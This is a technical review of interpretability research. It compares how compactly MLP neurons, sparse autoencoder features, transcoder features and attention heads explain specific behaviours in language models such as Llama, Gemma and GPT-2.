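Two hundred neurons in Llama is far fewer than the 1,500 coordinates that Marks and colleagues needed for half the performance in a much smaller model. Llama has 14,336 MLP activations in each of 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, and the MLP dictionaries together hold about 1.05 million features. In the original comparison, features gained much of their lead from a far larger pool of candidates. Here their pool is only a little more than twice as large, so the neuron and feature counts can be fairly compared. By the same rough calculation as before,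 naming 200 neurons takes about 2,500 bits, slightly fewer than the 2,750 or so needed to name 200 features.

### What a faithfulness of nearly 1 covers

The 200 neurons depend on attention heads that don't count towards the circuit's size. Only MLP activations are nodes in this circuit, so only they can be ablated, and all the attention heads keep running on whatever the residual stream contains. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, attention has to carry the subject's number across the clause. The circuit therefore covers the MLPs' part of the behaviour but not how information moves between words.

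This also affects the scale of the score. The baseline in the faithfulness formula is the model with every node ablated, so it depends on the kind of node. If we set every MLP activation to its average, the attention heads can still carry number information from the subject's embedding to the last word, and the model may still do part of the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores 4.0 and the model with all MLP activations ablated scores 1.5. Faithfulness then measures how much of the remaining 2.5 points the circuit recovers, so a circuit that scores 3.9 gets (3.9 − 1.5) / 2.5 = 0.96. Ablating the entire residual stream would probably leave a much lower score, so a residual-stream circuit would have to recover more points for the same faithfulness.

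This problem doesn't affect the comparison between MLP activations and MLP features. The MLP's output is a linear function of its hidden layer, so setting every activation to its average also sets every output coordinate to its average. Setting all the features and the error to their averages gives the same vector. The three kinds of MLP circuit therefore start from the same baseline, and their scores are on the same scale, provided the averages come from the same sentences. The claim that neurons match features is well supported for the MLPs, but it doesn't extend to the residual stream or the attention outputs, which have no hidden layer with its own axes.

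As in the original experiment, the search could select error nodes, which hold what the SAE fails to reconstruct, along with the features. The SAE curves therefore show how well features and error nodes perform together. The neurons tied with that combination without similar help, which strengthens the case that neurons are at least as good as features.

### The connections are not sparse

A circuit also includes the connections between its units, and the neuron circuits look much less compact when these are counted. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and scored the connection between each pair. The score is the share of the target neuron's activation that comes from the source neuron, multiplied by the target's effect on the output. For example, if 30 percent of the target's activation comes from the source and the target contributes 0.5 to the logit difference,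 the connection scores 0.15.

They tried three ways of computing the first part. One used integrated gradients. Another used RelP and counted every route from source to target, including those through other neurons in between. The third also used RelP but blocked the gradient at the MLPs in between, so that it measured only the direct effect. The third did best, as we would expect. The second method counts the same influence in several places, because its score for the connection from A to C includes influence that travels from A to B and then from B to C.

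With direct effects, the circuit reached over 80 percent faithfulness with about 100,000 connections, which Arora and colleagues give as 10 percent of the candidates. Those figures are inconsistent, because a thousand neurons form about 500,000 pairs, which is also the maximum they state, and 100,000 is 20 percent of that. If neurons in the same layer can't connect to each other, there are fewer candidates and the share is even higher. Either the circuit had closer to 50,000 connections or it kept about a fifth of the candidates.

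Even the lower figure gives each of the 1,000 neurons an average of 50 incoming connections. That is also a lot of connections for the score they achieve. A set of 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 connections among its members, and 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness when the experiment left all the connections in place. The two tests aren't identical, since the connection scores come from individual examples, but the ranking evidently includes many connections involving neurons that matter little. Someone trying to follow the circuit step by step would get more help from sparse connections than from a short list of neurons, and this experiment doesn't provide sparse connections.

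### Beyond agreement

All of these scores come from one family of tasks, in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. The test sentences contain different nouns from the search sentences but follow the same four templates. Grammar of this kind is extremely common in text and has a single right answer, so training may well produce neurons dedicated to it.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most affected the next-token prediction. They then linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together on the same prompts and split the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons.

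To count as an explanation of a new prompt, a community had to pass three tests. Removing it had to change the model's prediction substantially. Removing all the MLP neurons in the layers concerned also had to change the prediction, because otherwise there would be nothing in those layers to explain. Finally, removing all the neurons in those layers except the community had to leave the prediction almost the same.

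A community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The rate was 6.7 percent for communities of at most 16 neurons and 3.3 percent for communities that had to explain at least twelve layers at once. Explaining a layer is a limited claim here, because the rest of the model runs unchanged. On about nine prompts in ten, the search found no small group of neurons that accounted for even one layer's contribution.

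One of the successful communities has only six neurons, in six layers, which make the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured the change in prediction with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping them and removing nearly all of the roughly 86,000 other neurons in those layers gave a median of only 0.053.

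The six neurons can also compensate for one another. On prompts where the community passed its tests, removing any one neuron barely changed the prediction, even though the strongest could produce most of the effect alone. Chen and colleagues warned about this kind of redundancy, and Shilov and colleagues found it by removing every possible combination of the neurons.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort the communities by function. Grammar accounted for 2.9 percent of the communities but 15.3 percent of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. One community of nine neurons, for example, determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there". Retrieval and computation, which include arithmetic, accounted for only 2.9 percent of the explained prompts. The agreement benchmark is therefore probably among the more favourable ones for neurons.

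Neuron coverage could be higher than the reported 10.3 percent, however. The search looked only at the last token of each prompt, so it could not find a mechanism spread over several positions. It also assigned each neuron to a single community at each setting, even if the neuron belongs in several. Shilov and colleagues note that it could miss a behaviour because the prompts contained too few examples. They did not run the same tests on SAE features, so nobody knows whether features would cover more.

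Such small counts also leave out some neurons that are almost always active. In the experiment with "an", Shilov and colleagues kept four "always on" neurons active and didn't count them towards the six. Three of those four are also among twelve neurons that Arora and colleagues removed by hand from the circuits in their case studies, because the twelve appeared in every dataset and at many positions. Both exclusions are reasonable because such neurons reveal little about any one task, but the model does depend on them.

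### How many neurons a model needs at once

Another test of sparsity measures how many neurons a model needs to process ordinary text, rather than to perform a specific behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9 percent. This result and Shilov and colleagues' are not fully independent, because the two papers share an author and most of the work for both was done at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

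The 7.8 percent that remain come to 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model and left untouched one expert that is active on every token. inneratom-ai applies the same limit of a 2.9 percent rise in loss to 23 open models. Among the Gemma 3 models, which have no router, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token rises about twentyfold because the larger models have many more neurons.

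For someone reading a circuit, the number of neurons the model uses per token matters more than the share. But this number covers everything the model does with a token, and most of that is unrelated to any one behaviour. A model could use thousands of neurons and still choose between "is" and "are" with a few dozen.

Facts seem to be spread across more neurons than grammar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They add that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a larger circuit can still be readable. But the need to change so many neurons makes it unlikely that 200 will be a typical circuit size for every task.

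### Architectures that make neurons sparser

Arora and colleagues suggest that the design of newer models may favour neurons. Pythia-70M has ordinary MLPs, while Llama and Gemma have gated ones, in which one projection can switch another off. They think gating may let a model pack in more features without making its activations less sparse. However, they did not compare models that differ only in gating, and their experiments don't include Pythia-70M. It is therefore still unknown how much smaller Pythia-70M's neuron circuits would have been if Marks and colleagues had searched its MLP activations.

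Mixture-of-experts layers restrict neurons further, since most can't contribute at all on a given token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a preliminary look at how circuits are spread across experts. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, each layer has one shared expert and 128 others, of which the router chooses 8 per token. The Gini index of influence across experts averaged 0.92, where 0 means all experts have equal influence and values near 1 mean one expert has almost all of it. Dividing each neuron's influence evenly among the eight active experts would have given 0.62. In two other models, manual inspection of a few circuits showed that many layers had one dominant expert, whose neurons responded to similar themes.

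If this holds up, a circuit in such a model might be easier to describe as a handful of experts, each with a few neurons. But the same paper suggests that each expert may still represent its features as combinations of several neurons, in which case even a small circuit would contain polysemantic neurons.

Researchers can also train models for sparsity directly. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer models on simple children's stories. Each MLP in their main model has 8,192 neurons, and a rule called TopK sets all but the 8 most active to zero on every token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduces 95 percent of that probability, and 20 percent of it remains when the circuit is removed. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts,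 and 14 of the circuits reached 95 percent within 50 neurons. The median size was 12.

These circuits are much smaller than the 200 neurons in Llama, but the sizes aren't directly comparable. Each small circuit explains one prediction on one prompt, and its neurons were chosen by their effect on that same prediction, whereas the agreement circuits had to work on sentences not used in the search. The model's design also limits circuit size, because with 8 active neurons in each of five layers, a ten-word prompt has only about 400 active neurons to choose from. The sparse model is also much wider than a dense model with about the same loss, which had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many.

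TopK limits how many neurons are active but leaves their connections dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead force most of the model's weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Korznikov and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as compact and open to inspection. This approach directly addresses the problem Arora and colleagues had with their 100,000 connections. But it requires training a new model, so it can't show whether neurons or features make better circuits in an existing model like Llama.

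## Do transcoder features do better than neurons?

On subject-verb agreement, circuits of MLP activations were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Transcoder features are a tougher comparison for neurons because they imitate what the MLP computes rather than just reconstructing an activation. On current evidence, transcoder features beat neurons at picking out very specific things, such as a particular two-word phrase, and at reconstructing an MLP's output from a few active units. But in the later layers of recent models, many active features are close copies of single neurons, and the neurons do better on some tests of how the MLP behaves.

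### Tracing a connection through an MLP

Connections between SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP. A feature on the MLP's input shifts the inputs of thousands of neurons, each neuron applies its nonlinearity, and a feature on the MLP's output is computed from a weighted sum of the results. If the nonlinearity is a ReLU, a neuron passes the shift on when it is active and blocks it when it isn't. The strength of the connection between the two features therefore varies with the model's input.

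*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses an example about surnames to illustrate the limits of patching on a single sentence. Suppose patching on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when the Polish-surname feature is active.

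A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with a wide layer of sparse features:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  TC(x) = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and TC(x) is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The training loss is the squared error of that estimate plus the usual penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. A later transcoder reads from the same stream, so the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature k at the same token is

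contribution of i to k = fᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eₖ)

The dot product in brackets depends only on the weights, so only the activation fᵢ(x) changes from input to input. For example, if the dot product is 0.4 and feature i has an activation of 5, feature i adds 2 to the input of feature k. If feature i is inactive, it adds nothing. For connections between different tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues add the attention head's weights to the calculation. Like RelP, the method takes the attention pattern as given.

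Weights alone can suggest what a feature means. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding shows which tokens activate it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

As with transcoder features, the direct contribution of one ordinary MLP neuron to another in a later layer is its activation times a fixed dot product. The first neuron writes along a fixed vector, its column of W_out, and the second reads along a fixed vector, its row of W_in. This holds only approximately for gated neurons, which read along two vectors at once. The decomposition is therefore a good reason to prefer transcoders to SAEs, but not to neurons.

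Researchers also cannot read a circuit directly from the fixed weights. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large dot product. For a feature that promotes the names of games, they found that many of the strongest connections by weight alone were to features with no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by multiplying each weight by E[fₖ fᵢ] / E[fₖ], which is the average strength of the earlier feature, weighted by how active the later one is. But these averages come from running the model on text and changed the ranking a great deal, so the improved list depends on more than the weights.

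### Transcoders against SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B with a range of sparsity penalties. They replaced the real MLP output with the output of each transcoder or SAE and measured, on 3.2 million tokens, how much the model's prediction loss rose. At the same average number of active features, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, the researchers chose the learning rate by testing only transcoders, so a different rate might have helped the SAEs.

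They also compared interpretability blind, by shuffling together 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and looking at the text that activated each one most strongly. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to mean much with 50 of each. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

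So transcoders make connections easier to trace, and they seem no less accurate or readable than SAEs. Neither of these tests included neurons.

### The "greater-than" test

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons on one task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. An earlier analysis had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this task. Dunefsky and colleagues generated 100 such prompts, one for each two-digit ending, and ranked the layer's transcoder features by how much their activations varied across the prompts. Then they kept the top k features, set the rest to zero, and measured how strongly the model still preferred later years to earlier ones. They did the same with the layer's neurons.

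A few transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. The top three features are also easy to understand, since each responds to starting years in a certain range and raises the probability of the years after them. But the advantage held only up to 23 features. The 24th raised the probability of all years about equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues plotted a second curve without this feature, but they could make that correction only after seeing the result. The full transcoder still didn't match the original model.

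The neurons were also ranked by a weak criterion, the variance of their activations. Variance measures how much a neuron's activation changes across the prompts, not how much it affects the answer, and on subject-verb agreement a better ranking made neuron circuits considerably smaller. Setting the remaining units to zero probably hurt the neurons more as well. A transcoder feature is already zero on most inputs, and the constant b_dec stays in place. GPT-2's neurons usually have nonzero averages, so zeroing them removes a constant part of the MLP's output along with the information about the year. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a few features can describe this layer's role in the task, but it doesn't show how few neurons could do the same with a better ranking and mean ablation.

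### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLPs at once. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The estimate of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ W_dec⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ f⁽ᵏ⁾, summed over all layers k up to l

The largest CLT trained on an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

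Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP outputs with the CLT's estimates and called the result a replacement model. They tested it on prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of them.

A model that differs from the original half the time isn't a safe basis for explaining a particular prediction, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It adds the CLT's error back at every layer and holds the attention weights and normalisation at their values for that prompt. Its outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. They use this model to build an attribution graph, whose nodes represent features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs.

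The added errors guarantee that the two models match exactly on one prompt, so the match doesn't show that they work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed activations in both models and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

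The CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores. Their graphs also had shorter paths from input to output. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT's graphs also depended less on error nodes. The replacement score measures this as the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without ending at an error node. For another prompt, it was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

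A shorter path can be less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaces them all with features in layer 1. The CLT's graph is easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction that Ameisen and colleagues saw in the per-layer version, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model works that way, the CLT's shorter explanation gets the mechanism wrong.

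### Which neurons the transcoders beat

Ameisen and colleagues also report that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons. They made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero, and they tried a range of thresholds. For the attribution graphs, they chose the threshold at which the neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries.

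Arora and colleagues object that the most direct comparison would keep the gradient-based tracing method and replace the CLT's features with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues did build graphs from neurons, but only from those above the threshold, so the objection holds for the full set of neurons.

Selecting neurons by activation can give different results from selecting them by attribution, because a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one neuron has an activation of 0.5 and each unit of activation adds 4 to the output score, while another has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.1. The first contributes 2 and the second 0.3, so attribution ranks the first higher, but an activation threshold of 1 removes it and keeps the second. Activations can also differ in scale between layers, in which case a single threshold removes a much larger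 share of neurons from some layers than from others.

Earlier work had used a CLT to study how Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues applied this kind of tracing to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same question and found 257 with high attribution scores. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match those in the CLT study, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

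This shows that neurons can reproduce a circuit first found with a CLT, which is useful because training a CLT takes a lot of compute. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for and selected the 23 neurons by hand. The two studies also used different models, so we can't use them to determine which kind of unit gives the smaller or more accurate circuit.

### Features that copy neurons

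In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared every transcoder feature's encoder and decoder vectors with those of the neurons in the same MLP to see what transcoders learn that the neurons don't already provide.

For a gated neuron, this first requires finding a single encoder vector. The neuron's activation is a = φ(g) · u, where g and u are the projections of the input onto the weight vectors w_gate and w_up. When g is large, φ(g) ≈ g, so a ≈ g · u, and its gradient with respect to the input is about u·w_gate + g·w_up. If g and u have similar magnitudes, the gradient points roughly along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Each gated neuron therefore behaves like two units, one for positive activations and one for negative.

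Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both match those of the same neuron with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream rarely have a similarity above 0.1.

They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With a threshold of 0.6, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, neuron features made up 5.9 to 37.1 percent of the dictionary but 57.9 to 82.8 percent of the features active on a typical token. Their share of active features was larger because they were active over ten times as often as other features. Both shares were highest in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

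Those figures are for one favourable layer and the looser threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of active features averaged over the second half of each model's layers ranged from 14 to 59 percent, and it was above 50 percent for seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half of the layers, it ranged from 10 to 46 percent.

Neuron features are also common in circuits. In attribution graphs, they made up about 40 percent or more of the features in the last third of the layers. They made up at most a third of the features in the first third of the layers, and that share fell when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most influential features.

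Transcoder features that closely match single neurons can still improve on them. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, these features were active about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so they probably leave out many of the weaker activations, where neurons are most polysemantic. Some features also improve on neurons by combining them. When the same model translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activate, while the transcoder has cleaner features for "red" that each combine two to four neurons.

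The remaining features are harder to assess. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and checked which features appeared in both. With a TopK transcoder of about 256,000 features, about 20,400 appeared in both, and 12,600 of these were copies of neurons. They conclude that most of the features transcoders learn reliably are copies of neurons.

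But Shabalin and Piotrowski's own results with another type of transcoder, JumpReLU, suggest it is too early to treat every feature that isn't a neuron copy as noise. A JumpReLU transcoder sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and most of the 13 published transcoders are of this type. At the same width, about 67,000 JumpReLU features reappeared, but only about 13,000 features in the whole dictionary were neuron features, so at least 54,000 reproducible features didn't match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave these features for future work.

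They also tested how well each group of features matches the MLP's Jacobian, the table of slopes showing how a small change in each input coordinate would change each output coordinate. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other features alone about 0.05. The other features may help reconstruct the MLP's output, but they capture little of how it responds to changes in its input. That matters for circuits because their connections are claims about how one unit responds to another.

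### Neurons and transcoders at equal sparsity

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran several tests on the same models and layers, with about the same number of active units per token for neurons and transcoders. They kept the k neurons with the largest activations and counted positive and negative activations as separate units. The results depend on the test:

| Test | Which did better | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
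| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders | The neurons had a trained linear map to correct their output; a second map, from the layer's input, narrowed the gap |
| Keeping the model's next-token predictions, measured by KL divergence | Neurons | Only with the trained linear map; without it, neurons did badly in Gemma 3 4B |
| Matching the MLP's Jacobian in later layers | Neurons, by 0.1 to 0.2 | No extra training; the comparison covered six Gemma transcoders |
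| Replacement score of attribution graphs | Mixed | Google's Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, but TopK transcoders did not |

The prediction test somewhat favours neurons, because their extra training directly rewarded matching the full model's predictions and the published transcoders didn't get the same correction. The Jacobian test also favours neurons to some extent, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron and the pruned version keeps some of those terms exactly. At most, we can say that neurons need little or no training to compete with transcoders at capturing how the MLP behaves, while transcoders need fewer active units to reconstruct its output.

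The clearest remaining advantage of transcoders over neurons is in detecting very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers. For each pair, they found the single unit that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair in 75.6 percent of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons. The result depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 percent for a transcoder with a special training objective and 2.6 percent for a plain TopK one.

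For broader concepts, such as sentiment, toxicity and the language of a text, single neurons did better than single transcoder features. Across 113 classification tasks, the best neuron scored higher on average than the best feature in all nine combinations of model and dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.883 for neurons and 0.843 for features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

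Circuits of transcoder features and neurons have been compared almost directly on one behaviour, adding two numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had found 28 neurons in layer 18 that are central to this behaviour, and zeroing them lowers the model's accuracy from about 94 percent to 23.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same criterion to select features from a transcoder for that layer and found 87. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, a slightly smaller drop from about three times as many units. Part of the difference in number comes from how the units are counted, since 28 neurons make 56 units if each sign counts separately.

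Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched neurons, and removing only those left accuracy at 75.2 percent. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy 45 points further than removing the 63 alone. The 24 features evidently do something that the neuron features can partly compensate for, and testing one group at a time misses this kind of redundancy.

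None of these studies ranks neurons and transcoder features with the same attribution method, on the same behaviour, and plots faithfulness against circuit size, which would settle the matter for circuits. Arora and colleagues made this comparison for SAE features but not for transcoder features. For cross-layer transcoders, even the sparsity-matched tests are missing. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two small cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron. These features could be capturing computations spread over several layers, which no single neuron could represent, or they could be departing from what the model does.

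There is little evidence on mixture-of-experts models either, although many current models use this design. A single layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 units if positive and negative activations count separately. A typical transcoder has about as many features (262,144). The transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on one such layer had a matching feature for only 25.6 percent of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders for these models, but they haven't compared transcoder circuits with neuron circuits in them.

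## How do feature circuits compare with circuits of attention heads?

The comparisons so far mostly concern MLPs. When a behaviour depends on moving information between words, the usual unit is the whole attention head. Models with a few billion parameters typically have between a few hundred and about a thousand heads to search, far fewer than they have neurons. Using heads requires no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error, because their outputs add up exactly to what the attention layer writes. But a head is coarse and may do several jobs. So far, SAE features have been more useful for explaining what the heads in a circuit do than for replacing them.

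### The 26 heads for indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit of attention heads, found in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper measures performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averages 3.56, and GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on 99.3 percent of prompts.

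Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen later component, and measured how far performance fell. This first identified the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence where those heads attend, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

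| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and pass on a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Fetch the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
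| Name mover heads | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | The last word | Copy the name if the name movers are knocked out |

Together, the heads find the repeated name, rule it out and copy the remaining one. Wang and colleagues also tested the heads' individual roles. For example, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

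If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, as this explanation implies, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23 percent of the time, while mentioning "John" a third time didn't hurt its accuracy. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

### What the head circuit leaves out

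When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. They didn't subtract a fully ablated baseline, so this figure isn't quite the faithfulness defined earlier.

The circuit did less well on a completeness test that is stricter than the usual one. The test requires that removing any set of heads from the circuit leaves about the same performance as removing that set from the full model. The circuit passed for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two performances differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original performance.

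Redundancy is one reason such tests are hard to pass. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, performance dropped by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They found the eight backup heads only after this knockout, so an ordinary search would have missed them.

The count of 26 also excludes the MLPs, which kept running throughout. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads are the attention part of a larger mechanism, just as the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement are the MLP part of another.

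The nodes are also only partly explained. Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads carry a "position signal" about where the repeated name first appeared, and that this signal matters more than the name itself, but they couldn't determine what the signal consists of. Each head writes a vector at every token, and we can know that a head matters without knowing which part of its vector is important.

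### Splitting attention outputs into features

An SAE trained on attention outputs can separate the parts. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small. They joined the outputs of the layer's 12 heads into one long vector, so that a feature could combine several heads. Because each stretch of the vector belongs to a known head, they could also trace a feature back to the heads that produce it:

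share of head k in feature i = ‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢ,ⱼ‖

Here dᵢ,ₖ is the part of feature i's direction that belongs to head k. If one head's part has length 0.8 and the lengths of the other heads' parts add up to 0.2, the first head's share is 80 percent.

The dictionaries averaged 3 to 21 active features per token, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's real output with their reconstructions kept 76 to 99 percent of the layer's contribution to next-token prediction. Kissane and colleagues judged about 80 percent of a small sample of features interpretable.

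They then looked at the ten features most strongly tied to each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 percent of the heads do at least two different jobs. Another eight heads had just one or two exceptions among their ten features, and counting them as single-purpose would lower the estimate to about 85 percent. They also labelled one head polysemantic although its ten features all tracked the topic of the text, which someone else might reasonably call a single job.

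An ablation test that didn't use SAEs also supported the interpretation of one of the polysemantic heads. The head's features suggested that it copies digits and completes web links, and ablating it harmed predictions on both tasks more than ablating any other head in the same layer did.

Polysemantic heads may be less of a problem in a circuit for one narrow task. A head that copies digits in one text and completes links in another can still have a clear role in IOI prompts, which contain neither. Polysemanticity is a bigger problem when switching off a head to change one behaviour, because this would also disrupt the head's other functions.

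### What features added to the known circuit

Kissane and colleagues used their features to work out the position signal. Layer 5 contains some of the circuit's induction heads, and hundreds of the layer's features are active at the second mention of the name on at least some prompts. The researchers set each of these features to zero in turn, and only three lowered average performance by more than 0.2 when zeroed. All three respond to repeated words that earlier stood next to "and", two if the word came before "and" and one if it came after.

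This suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this without SAEs, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with their values on altered prompts. They changed all the names and added filler text that shifted the positions of the names and the distance between them, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 percent of its performance, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 percent.

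The signal depends on "and", but probably not on that word alone. When "plus" replaced "and", the model kept 68 percent, and a related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or".

Analyzing the features also corrected the description of the S-inhibition heads. Kissane and colleagues studied how one of these heads affects one name mover's attention. They rewrote both sides of the calculation as sums of features and tabulated how much each pair of features raises or lowers the attention score. Eight pairs explained 62 percent of the variation in the scores over 100 prompts.

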